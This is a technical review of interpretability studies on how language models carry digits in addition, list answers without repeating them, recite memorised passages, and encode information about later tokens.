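In *The Lookahead Limitation*, a model either has enough information to determine the carry or has to guess. Wen, Zhu and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time (*The Shape of Addition*, 2026). They had the model add three ten-digit numbers and examined its internal values at each digit of the answer, stopping at the first mistake so that the earlier digits were always correct. The model got the whole answer right 28% of the time.

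They define a quantity Φ that combines all the columns to the right of the current digit:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the digit sum of the next column, r₂ that of the one after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 256 + 142 it is 0.98, so the carry is 0.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. If so, mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The measured error rates followed this pattern, and the best-fitting standard deviation for the error in Φ was about 0.05. In a sample at one digit position, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, which is what a wrong carry would produce.

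With the same error of 0.05 on the shorter sums, the model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time for 147 + 255, where Φ is 1.02, but only about 2% of the time for 150 + 240, where Φ is 0.90. The tens add up to 9 in both sums, and they would be equally difficult under the shortcut. A noisy estimate could therefore explain why Gemma and Mistral do better than guessing when the tens add up to 9, although nobody has fitted this noise model to their errors. The fitted error also grew when Qwen3-4B added more numbers, from 0.05 with three to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five.

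The researchers also used two probes to correct the model's digits, one reading the column's digit sum and the other reading Φ. This got 86.7% of digits right. The carry was the less reliable of the two signals, since replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated digit sum with the true one raised it to only 90.5%.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the carry signal affects the output by steering the model's last layer along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. Steering changed the digit, and answers with Φ close to a whole number needed less of it. But the last layer is so close to the output that almost any movement from the internal state for "4" towards the state for "5" would change the digit. The experiment doesn't show where the model computes the carry, and they acknowledge that they have not located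 a circuit.

### Whether the circuit stays the same for longer numbers

A person who knows how to add can use the same method for two digits or eight. Sun tested whether Gemma 2 2B does too. He ran 64 circuit searches, one for each pairing of addend lengths from one to eight digits, using next-token patching to score the whole answer. He then compared how similarly the searches ranked the model's roughly 79,000 edges.

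The searches fell into about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The order of the numbers affected both the circuit and the accuracy, even though it doesn't change the sum. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer, but it could drop steeply between families, for example when the second of two six-digit numbers gained a digit.

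The number of families depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. Sun used a rank correlation threshold of 0.6. At 0.4, all 64 searches form a single family, so the model seems to use some of the same components for every length. At thresholds close to 1, every combination has its own circuit. The link between circuits and accuracy is a correlation, so it does not show that changing circuits causes the errors.

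Some of the differences may come from the score, which adds up the effects on all the digits of the answer. A longer answer therefore gives more weight to what the model does at the later digits, so answers of different lengths could produce different rankings even if the model computed each digit the same way. Comparing the circuits for one digit at a time, such as the units digit of a four-digit and a five-digit answer, would avoid this problem.

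### Small transformers trained only on addition

The limits on carrying don't seem to come from the transformer architecture. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer model to add five-digit numbers. It learned to compute each digit of the answer separately, by combining the sum of the digits in that column with carry information from the two columns to the right. It handled simple carries but failed on sums such as 445 + 555, where the carry passes through several columns. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes a similar limit, with each attention head covering only three adjacent digits.

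Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer models, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns receive a carry, and the last MLP adds it. A small model in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), trained to use as few attention connections as possible, attends to the carry only in sums that need it.

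Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained models with two or three layers that solve sums with even long chains of carries. Such chains are rare in random sums. Three particular columns all add up to 9 in only one sum out of a thousand, so the researchers added many more such sums to the training data. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

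They describe these models' method as follows. A column's state is 1 if its digits add up to 10 or more, which always produces a carry, 0 if they add up to 8 or less, which never does, and U (uncertain) if they add up to 9. The carry into a column is the state of the first column to its right that is not U. In 147 + 255, the tens column is U and the units column is 1, so the carry into the hundreds is 1 and the answer starts with "4". This method works from left to right, the order in which the model reads and writes.

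The researchers found the components this method requires in all 27 accurate models that had learned addition, alone or with subtraction. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The model retained 94% of its accuracy on addition, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. With the chosen 48, it retained 62% in a harsher test that replaced the other components' outputs with those from different sums. In the four models they studied most closely, when they patched only the carry that decides a digit, only that digit changed.

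These models show that a transformer can work out a long chain of carries before it writes the first digit. Each handles numbers of a fixed length, so they don't show that one model would apply the method to any length, which is what Sun tested in Gemma. General-purpose models may never have needed to learn the method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small multiplication model. It suggests that the training data of general-purpose models "never forced a systematic carry". Looking one column ahead is enough for about nine out of ten random sums of two numbers, so a model gains little from a more exact method.

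## Lists of answers without repetition

Given the prompt "List three cities from China:", Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. At every step, the model has to recall Chinese cities and avoid the ones already in the text. Shanghai is a correct answer whether or not the model has already written Beijing, so the earlier answer matters mainly because the model must not repeat it. The digits of a sum, by contrast, depend on one another through carries.

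In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how this model and Mistral-7B-Instruct do both. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. To examine one step, they gave each model the prompt and its own answers so far, such as "List three cities from China: 1. Beijing 2." The model predicts the first token of the next answer at the last position of this text.

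### Two hypotheses

A model listing Chinese cities might promote (raise the logit of) a different answer at each step, such as "Beijing" at step 1 and "Shanghai" at step 2, and so have no repeated answers to suppress. Alternatively, it might promote all the answers at every step and separately suppress those it has already used.

The second hypothesis works because the residual stream is a sum. In this example with made-up logits, the recall part of the model is the same at every step:

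| | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, at every step | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Suppression at step 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total at step 2 | 5 | **9** | 8 |
| Suppression at step 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total at step 3 | 5 | 4 | **8** |

The order of the cities follows from how strongly the model recalls each one and which ones it has already listed, so no component has to compute which city comes next.

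In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had already found evidence that models recall facts by addition. For questions with a single answer, they found several separate mechanisms that each contribute to the right answer's logit. None was sufficient alone, but their sum was much more reliable. Under Yan and Jia's second hypothesis, such a sum also includes a negative contribution.

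### Decoding what each component adds

To compare the hypotheses, Yan and Jia used the model's final matrix to convert the output of each attention and MLP layer at the last position into logits. If the model promotes a different answer at each step, the outputs at step 1 should favour only the first answer.

The MLP outputs gave positive logits to all three answers at every step. In the middle layers, attention mainly promoted the subject, such as "China". In deeper layers, attention promoted new answers and suppressed those already given, and the MLPs also lowered the logits of answers already given. This pattern supports the second hypothesis.

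"All answers" here means the three cities the model goes on to write, not every city in China. A high logit for "Shanghai" at step 1 doesn't show that the model has planned its second answer, since Shanghai would be a good candidate even if the model had to name only one city.

Yan and Jia warn that decoding may be unreliable in early layers, whose outputs are not yet in the form that the final matrix takes as input. A positive logit means little by itself, because softmax cancels any amount added equally to all tokens' logits. A later component can also undo what an earlier one wrote.

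### Causal tracing

Yan and Jia therefore also used causal tracing. This method adds noise to the vectors of chosen input tokens, which damages the model's prediction, and then restores individual internal values from the run without noise. A value matters if restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer again.

With noise on the subject tokens, the largest effects on the probability were around 0.55 or higher at all three steps. The important components were early-layer MLPs at the subject's position, and middle-layer attention and late-layer MLPs at the last position. This is consistent with the model first processing the name "China", then moving information about it to the last position, and finally using that information to promote cities.

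Noise on the previous answers had almost as large an effect, with peaks around 0.54 or higher. Early MLPs mattered at the positions of those answers, and late MLPs mattered at the last position. Attention at the last position mattered in the middle and final layers.

The model uses the answers it has already written, but causal tracing can't show what it uses them for. Adding noise to "Beijing" could make "Shanghai" less likely by removing the information the model uses to avoid repeating Beijing, or by removing a clue that the list is about Chinese cities.

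### Token Lens

Recall and suppression both affect the logits at the last position, so examining that position as a whole mixes them together. Yan and Jia separated them by the source tokens of the information. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, which makes it possible to calculate how much comes from "China" and how much from "Beijing".

Their method, Token Lens, adds up the contributions from a chosen set of tokens across all the heads in a layer and converts the total into logits. Leaving aside the rescaling before the final matrix, the calculation is

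TokenLens(T) = U · Σₕ Σ_{j∈T} aₕ(n, j) Oₕ vₕ(j).

T is the set of chosen tokens and n is the last position. aₕ(n, j) is head h's attention from n to position j, vₕ(j) is the vector it reads there, Oₕ is the matrix that writes the result into the residual stream, and U is the model's final matrix. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier split the outputs of individual heads by source token in a similar way.

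When T contained the subject, attention strongly raised the subject's own logit in the middle layers. It also raised the answers' logits by a smaller amount, particularly at layer 25 of 32. This direct effect on the answers was clearest for cities and much weaker for songs and films. From about layer 28, attention to the subject lowered the subject's logit, which makes sense because "China" is not a correct answer to a question about its cities.

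When T contained a previous answer, attention lowered that answer's logit in the final layers at both step 2 and step 3. Some tokens in the text therefore send the last position information that promotes cities, while others send information that suppresses a city already listed.

Yan and Jia also applied the method to the last token's attention to itself. From layer 28, this raised the logits of all three answers, and the current step's answer received the highest logit. By then, the last position already holds information that earlier layers gathered from the subject and previous answers. Attention to this position could only be amplifying the result, and Yan and Jia acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate recalling an answer from amplifying one already present.

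The word "cities" determines what kind of answer the model should give, but it belongs to none of these three groups of tokens. A related experiment suggests that such words matter. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two names, such as parent and child, just before the model writes the second name. Probes on the full outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct relation out of five 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 65% when the probes used only the contributions from the last token of the first name, so much of the information about the relation came from elsewhere in the text.

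### Knocking out attention

Token Lens covers only what attention writes. An MLP works on a residual stream that already combines information from many tokens, and its calculation is not a simple sum, so its output cannot be divided among those tokens in the same way. Yan and Jia instead removed the last position's attention to chosen tokens, setting those attention weights to zero in every layer. They then measured how the logits from each MLP changed:

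difference = logits(MLP output with attention) − logits(MLP output without it).

The sign of the difference for a token shows whether the MLP uses information from the chosen tokens to promote that token (positive) or suppress it (negative).

| Tokens that the last position can no longer attend to | Effect on the answers | Effect on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Positive for all three, from the middle layers onwards | Negative in later layers, mainly at steps 2 and 3 |
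| Previous answers | Negative for used answers from about layer 27, positive for new ones | |
| The last token itself | Negative for all three in late layers, most of all for the current one | Negative in late layers |

The top row shows how the model recalls answers. Attention brings information about "China" to the last position, and the MLPs use it to promote the cities. The MLPs do most of the promotion for songs and films too, where attention itself promotes the answers only weakly.

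The row for previous answers is the best evidence for separate suppression. At step 2, the earlier answer "Beijing" makes the MLPs lower the logit for "Beijing" and raise the logit for "Shanghai". A uniform shift in the logits could not produce these opposite changes, which removes one doubt about the decoded outputs. Attention already suppresses "Beijing" in the same layers, so Yan and Jia describe the MLPs as amplifying that signal.

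They did not expect previous answers to help the model recall new ones. One explanation they offer is that the model promoted all three cities when it predicted "Beijing" and can reuse the internal values from that step. But "Beijing" in the text is also a strong clue that more Chinese cities should follow, and that clue could help even if a person had typed "Beijing" into the prompt.

The negative values for the last token are harder to interpret. They mean the MLPs promoted the answers more strongly after the knockout. Yan and Jia think the MLPs were compensating for the missing attention, much as backup heads do in indirect object identification. The measure covers only what MLPs add directly to the logits, so it does not show how often the model would write "Beijing" twice after losing access to the first one.

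### How written answers direct the next step

The mechanism repeats because each answer becomes part of the input. After the model writes "Beijing", heads at the next prediction can attend to it and lower its logit. After "Shanghai", they can attend to both. In the acronym task, the model uses the last letter it wrote to find the right word to copy from, whereas here it uses the earlier answers to avoid repeating them.

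A further test would be to replace "Beijing" with "Guangzhou" at step 1 and let the model continue. If suppression depends on the written text, the model should suppress Guangzhou, and Beijing should become a likely second answer. If suppression depends instead on an internal record of the answers the model selected, Beijing might remain suppressed even though it is not in the text.

Suppression also has to depend on context, because a fixed rule that suppresses every earlier item would fail on lists that call for a repeat. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested twelve models on sentences where the context requires one country to appear twice, and on control sentences where it doesn't. The models generally repeated the country in the required cases and avoided repetition in the controls. Most models with fewer than 400 million parameters did worse. The smallest, Pythia-70m,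 often copied the most recent country in the controls, producing phrases like "Germany or Germany".

### Whether separate heads recall and suppress

Recall and suppression could still rely on the same attention heads. Yan and Jia checked this by decoding each head's output at the last position and examining the logits of the subject and the three answers. They counted a head as promoting a token if the token's logit was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in that layer, and as suppressing it if the logit was more than one standard deviation below.

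The more often a head promoted one of these tokens, the more often it tended to suppress one. Most heads did a moderate amount of both, and Yan and Jia conclude that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head with large outputs would cross both thresholds more often than one with small outputs, even if the two functions were unrelated. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model uses one shared mechanism.

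In the simpler task of choosing between two names, copying and suppression can develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* examined Pythia models early in training, when they tend to choose the repeated name instead of the correct one. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell as low as 32%. Several heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it put less than 1% of its attention on that name's second mention.

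Replacing this head's parameters with those from the fully trained model recovered 35% to 68% of the later improvement across three model sizes. A single head can thus account for much of the suppression in that task. Nobody has done the same experiment with lists, where the model may need to suppress several answers at once.

### Correct lists and first tokens

Yan and Jia analysed only responses in which all three answers were correct. This let them track three valid answers through every step, but it left out the model's mistakes. A wrong city could appear because the model promotes it during recall, while a repeated city could result from weak suppression. Yan and Jia suggest studying incorrect answers in future work.

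Such failures are common on harder lists. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions with three to ten answers, such as which Bruno Mars songs received a particular award nomination in a given period. Without extended reasoning, the best model scored below 37% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect items. Scores rose sharply when the models received the relevant Wikipedia page, so the main difficulty was recalling the answers. Unlike a request for any three cities in China, these questions require every correct answer, and the model must also decide when the list is finished.

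Yan and Jia also identify each answer by its first token, so they study how the model chooses "Los" but not how it goes on to write "Angeles".

Suppressing earlier answers is especially difficult when two answers begin with the same token. Llama's list of Meryl Streep films starts with "The Devil Wears Prada" and "The Iron Lady". At step 2, suppressing "The" would make both films less likely. To rule out only the first film, the model may have to suppress "Devil" at the next token instead, which a study of first tokens would miss.

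The choice of prompts also limits the findings. Yan and Jia varied the wording between models and topics but used only one template for each combination, so they could not isolate the effect of the wording.

### Longer lists

A model naming three cities has many unused answers left. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to name as many different animals as they could. The models' lists averaged 36 to 65 animals. The models tended to name a few related animals, such as sea creatures, and then switch to another category.

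In four of the models, the researchers used a linear map from each layer to the final one to estimate which tokens the model was likely to write. They counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring tokens were unused animals from the current category. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories. An animal's score also tended to rise before the model wrote it. These results fit the idea that models promote several possible answers at once. The count excludes used animals, so it can't show whether the model suppresses them. Like Yan and Jia, the researchers matched names longer than one token by their first token.

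In Gemma 2 9B, a count of the strongest tokens was a better predictor of switches than a count of all the unused animals in the category. This advantage was limited to late layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and was not statistically significant in Qwen2.5-7B. In these three models, the simpler count of unused animals explained the switches almost as well.

Leckie and colleagues also found a direction that controls switching in general. Steering Gemma 2 9B along it at layer 26 raised the share of animals that started a new category from 29% to 70%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 7%. In a published example of steering towards less switching, the model kept listing farm animals and wrote "Cow" and "Goat" four times each. Keeping the model in a category with few unused animals may have overridden its tendency to avoid repetition. But the model also repeated "Sloth" in the example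 steered towards more switching, so steering in either direction may weaken that tendency.

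## Memorised passages: starting a recitation and continuing it

When a model recites a passage from its training data, every token has to match, whereas a model naming three Chinese cities has many correct answers. Researchers usually call a passage memorised if the model, given 32 or 50 tokens of it and always picking the most probable next token, writes the next 32 or 50 exactly.

### Why recitation is a hard target

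One wrong token ends an exact recitation, so a small drop in per-token accuracy lowers the score a lot. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 61% of 50-token passages. At 95% accuracy, it completes only 8%. An ablation that makes the model slightly worse at everything can therefore appear to have removed a memory.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, ran into this problem when they removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL. Removing heads at random cut the number of recited passages from 5,540 to 330, but it also ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text, raising perplexity from 10 to 147 (lower is better). When they instead removed 729 heads that the model did not need for ordinary text, it recited 473 passages and perplexity fell slightly, so recitation counts alone would have wrongly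 favoured random removal.

Exact matching is also fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not exactly reproduce 10–20% of the passages they sampled from a public list of texts that Pythia models recite. Only a few tokens differed in these passages, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

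Any good language model would predict many of the tokens in a memorised passage even without having memorised it, so a circuit that predicts one of these tokens may have nothing to do with memorisation. Early in training, Pythia-1B could already predict more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite, given the correct text before each one. But it could also predict slightly more than half as many in passages it never learned to recite.

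### Control models

Researchers can identify the predictable tokens by training a second model that never sees the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia from the same checkpoint twice, once with new passages inserted repeatedly into the data and once without them as a control. They examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the first model had learned to recite. The control model also predicted about a quarter of these tokens, and they excluded that quarter from further analysis. Some of the passages were shuffled text with little or no predictable structure, so the share of predictable tokens is probably higher in ordinary prose.

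Pythia-6.9B also recites passages that seem to be rare in its training data. Just over half of those studied were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and 17% followed a simple pattern such as an ordered series of numbers. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model saw the passage could already write it.

Counterfactual memorisation turns this comparison into a score. If p is the opening of a passage and s is the rest, the score is

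E[ln P(s | p)] for models trained with the passage − E[ln P(s | p)] for models trained without it.

Computing it exactly requires training new models for each passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the original model. They divide P(s | p), the probability of the ending s after the opening p, by P(s), the average probability of s after openings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by", but it is also fairly likely after other openings, which lowers the ratio. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier definitions would label as memorised failed this test.

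The ratio correlated well with counterfactual memorisation in a small trial (0.71 over 50 examples), but it can also be high for unmemorised text that is predictable only from its opening. For example, the continuation of a numbered list is unlikely after a random opening and very likely after the start of that list, so its ratio is high even if the model has never seen it. A control model would identify this case.

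### Scoring the whole passage

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, treated the continuation as a single target. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found 442 paragraphs that it recites for 50 tokens. For comparison, they used paragraphs where the model matches at most the first 10 tokens. Their objective was to minimise

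C = −L(memorised) + KL(non-memorised),

where L is the summed log-probability of the continuation with its sign reversed, divided by its length. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on the comparison paragraphs move from the original ones. Minimising C makes the recitation less likely while leaving other text alone.

The gradients of C were largest for one attention head in layer 1. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, which also matter for recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look it up.

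Because C averages over 50 tokens, it cannot show whether the head helps start the recitation or helps with every later token. The comparison paragraphs were also less predictable than the memorised ones. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, report that 54% of the memorised samples were code, whose strict syntax limits what can come next. They trained classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns and found that attention in the lower layers was distinctive for passages the model could largely guess from the opening. For other memorised passages, the top layers' attention to nearby tokens was distinctive. Dentan and colleagues therefore doubt that the head found by Stoehr and colleagues matters for all kinds of recitation, although they did not test this by ablation.

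After excluding code and repetitive text, Eichin and colleagues found a similar head in larger models, but not in those with 1.4 billion parameters or more. When they removed the first head in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the model could recite only 6 of 64 memorised passages, and its loss on other passages rose moderately.

### Separating the start from the continuation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for circuits at particular tokens instead. They also used GPT-Neo 125M, with 4,047 Wikipedia passages from the Pile that it recites perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model's continuation no longer resembled the original passage. At this point, the model prefers a next token that leads away from the passage over the memorised token, which would lead back to it.

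They built two tasks around this point, each with pairs of prompts for patching:

| Task | Original prompt and next token | Altered prompt and next token |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization Decision | "… is a South Korean fencer" → "who" | "… is a South Korean sprinter" → "." |
| Branch Comparison | "… is a Polish weightlifter." → "He" | "… is a Polish weightlifter who" → "competed" |

The decision task concerns the token that would start the recitation. In the example, the memorised text continues with a full stop, but the model prefers "who". The altered prompt comes from a similar passage that the model has not memorised, where the model chooses a full stop. Patching values from the altered prompt into the original should make the model switch to the full stop.

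The branch task tests the prediction one token later. The original prompt now includes the memorised token, so the model is back on the passage. The altered prompt instead includes the token the model preferred, which leads away from the passage. Patching from the altered prompt should make the model abandon the recitation.

The researchers ranked the model's edges with a form of attribution patching and kept the smallest set that produced at least 85% of the effect of patching every edge. For the decision, they needed 141 edges (0.43% of the total) when they scored the logit difference between the memorised token and the model's own choice, but at least 1,923 when they scored only the memorised token's logit. For the continuation, they needed 78 edges to lower the memorised token's logit, but only 14 (0.04%) to stop that token from ranking first.

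### Testing each circuit on the other task

Lasy and colleagues then patched the 141 decision edges in the branch task. The table shows how often each token ranked first. The percentages can overlap because both branches sometimes continue with the same token.

| Edges patched | Memorised token | Token from the other branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 12.7% |
| 141 decision edges | 12.9% | 61.4% |
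| All | 13.3% | 94.5% |

Patching the decision circuit stopped the recitation as effectively as patching the whole model, but was less successful at moving the model to the other branch. In at least a quarter of cases the model predicted neither token, so some of the drop in recitation may reflect general damage to the prediction. However, patching random sets of edges had almost no effect, and damage alone would not explain the result in the opposite direction. When the researchers patched values from the memorised branch into the other one, the memorised token ranked first in 69% of cases, up from 13%.

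The continuation circuits did worse on the decision task:

| Edges patched | Logit of the memorised token | Logit of the model's own choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.66 | 13.02 | −1.36 |
| 14 continuation edges | 8.68 | 7.70 | 0.98 |
| 78 continuation edges | 10.30 | 8.28 | 2.02 |
| 141 continuation edges | 11.78 | 9.01 | 2.77 |
| All | 13.74 | 9.40 | 4.32 |

Patching the 14 edges lowers the memorised token's logit by almost 3. The logit difference still rises about 40% of the way to its target, but only because the other token's logit falls even more, so this measure makes the edges look moderately useful. Even the largest continuation circuit barely raises the memorised token's logit. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the circuit that starts a recitation can also control whether it continues, but the circuits for continuing cannot start one.

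The two cross-tests use different scores, which probably exaggerates the asymmetry. The branch task is scored by how often a token ranks first, and the circuit for that task needed far fewer edges under this score than under a logit score. The decision task requires the circuit to reproduce a change in logits, which is harder.

### Doubts about the 14 edges

Lasy and colleagues were "skeptical" of the 14-edge circuit because it was so small. They suggest it may be a critical but incomplete part of the mechanism. When they patched in zeros or average values instead of values from the paired prompts, the tokens they measured almost never ranked first, so the result depends heavily on how they built the pairs. They also note that attribution patching only approximates real patching, and that they studied one small model.

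The design of the branch task may explain the circuit's size. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so a circuit can tell them apart by passing on whether that token was "." or "who". Many language models would predict "He" after the full stop and a verb after "who", whether or not they were trained on the biography. Running the same prompts through a control model would show how much of this circuit is related to memorisation.

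The decision task has a related weakness, because neither of its prompts leads to a recitation. The original drifts away from the memorised passage, and the altered prompt comes from text the model has not memorised. The 141 edges can switch the model to the token that would start the recitation, but the model may retrieve the passage differently when it recites it without intervention.

Tests on code, emails and web pages also suggest that stopping a recitation is easier than starting one. On web pages, patching the 14 edges to stop a recitation reduced the share of cases where the memorised token ranked first from 90.5% to 4.5%. The other branch's token ranked first in only 18% of cases, so neither token ranked first in more than three-quarters of them. Patching the edges to start a recitation raised the memorised token's share from 5.2% to only 23.8%. Lasy and colleagues infer that the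 mechanisms for starting a recitation differ between kinds of text. Another possible explanation is that the patch stops recitations mainly by disrupting the prediction, since unrelated tokens ranked first so often.

### A small trigger and a distributed store

Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text is stored throughout the model. This would explain why they could easily stop recitations, even though Stoehr and colleagues found memorised paragraphs hard to disrupt or overwrite.

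Later studies support the distributed store more clearly than the trigger. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed different sets of heads, chosen for being unnecessary on two benchmarks, and recitation fell by 44–94% across three models. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited MLP weights in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by removing directions that matter little on average across ordinary text. Exact recitation of passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and recitation of a separate set of historical quotations fell to 16.1%, so the edit was not specific to a few passages. The edit also reduced accuracy on arithmetic to about 70% of its original level, which suggests that recitation shares these weights with other abilities.

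In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models from six families. They found a small subset of heads that matters for reciting most kinds of text, but the layers containing the important heads differ between families. A circuit from GPT-Neo may therefore be a poor guide to other models.

These ablations apply to the whole recitation, so none of them separates starting a passage from continuing it. Recording where the first wrong token appears would help, because damaging a trigger should cause errors at the start, while weakening every prediction should cause them throughout the passage.

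### How the source of each token changes

Huang and colleagues tested whether tokens further into a memorised passage still depend on the prompt. They gave a model the prompt and the memorised text up to a given token, then replaced the internal state at one position in the prompt with a state from unrelated text. Some predicted tokens changed, so they depended on the prompt, while others stayed the same, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening bracket just before it. The share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on. This method may understate the prompt's influence, since the model could recover the same information from another position.

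They also copied internal states at the prompt positions from the model that had memorised a passage into the control model. This could make the control model write the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. After the first new token, the control model has to process each new position with weights that never learned the passage. A model may retrieve a word like "waxwing" once and then spell it out, but the state at the end of a prompt does not seem to contain a whole passage.

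A circuit found at one position of a passage therefore may not explain the next. One token may depend on a rare word in the prompt, another on grammar, and a third on the few tokens just before it. Explaining a full recitation would require a separate search at each position, with a control model to identify the tokens that can be predicted without memorising the passage. Lasy and colleagues' two tasks cover two neighbouring positions in a 50-token continuation.

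## What earlier positions reveal about later tokens

Huang and colleagues copied internal states from a prompt and found that these could continue a memorised passage for only a few tokens. Other researchers have measured how far ahead internal states contain information about later tokens in ordinary text, stories and written reasoning. They have also asked why a model trained to predict one token would have this information.

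### Future Lens

GPT-J-6B completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", predicting "New" at the position of "in". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the residual stream at a position like this also encodes later tokens, here "York" and "City".

Future Lens first trained linear models to predict a later token from the residual stream at one position. It also copied this residual stream into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let GPT-J predict from there. Because a handwritten prompt may extract the information poorly, it also trained ten vectors to use as the prompt instead.

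For the second token ahead ("York" in the example), the trained prompt matched GPT-J's original output in just over 48% of cases. In the middle layer where the trained prompt worked best, the linear models matched the output in about 25% of cases and the handwritten prompts in about 20%. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, matched the output in 20.1% of cases.

The 48% figure probably overstates how much the copied state contains. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. The prompt methods also used a forced prefix, so GPT-J had "New" in its input when it predicted "York". Running the trained prompt with "New" but without the copied state would have shown how much the state contributes.

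Accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer, but for later tokens it peaked in the middle layers. Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. When GPT-J was at least 90% confident in its next token, the trained prompt recovered the token after that 95% of the time, compared with 26% when confidence was below 30%. Names that span several tokens were no easier than other text.

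### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations for why earlier positions can reveal later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For example, recognising that a sentence is about New York helps the model predict "New" and then "York".

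Pre-caching is possible because each prediction depends on values from earlier positions. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the computation at those positions as well as at the current one. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier values, but training never changes those values for the benefit of a later prediction. The myopia gap is

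gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model,

where the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token. A large gap means that pre-caching matters.

They first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model receives a series of random numbers xₙ. With probability p, the correct output at position n is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀),

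and otherwise it is just xₙ. The sine of the current number is useless now but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer model can compute each sine in its first layer as the number arrives and add up the stored values in its second. Without pre-caching, it would have to compute ten sines at once.

In the models trained the ordinary way, a linear probe recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. The myopic models had errors of about 1 or more. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26, so the myopic models had learned very little.

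On English text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on 64-token passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier values from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. It lowers the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94% as much, so most of the useful information at earlier positions is there without pre-caching. The third model only has to predict the next token because another model has already prepared the earlier values. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which suggests that preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one.

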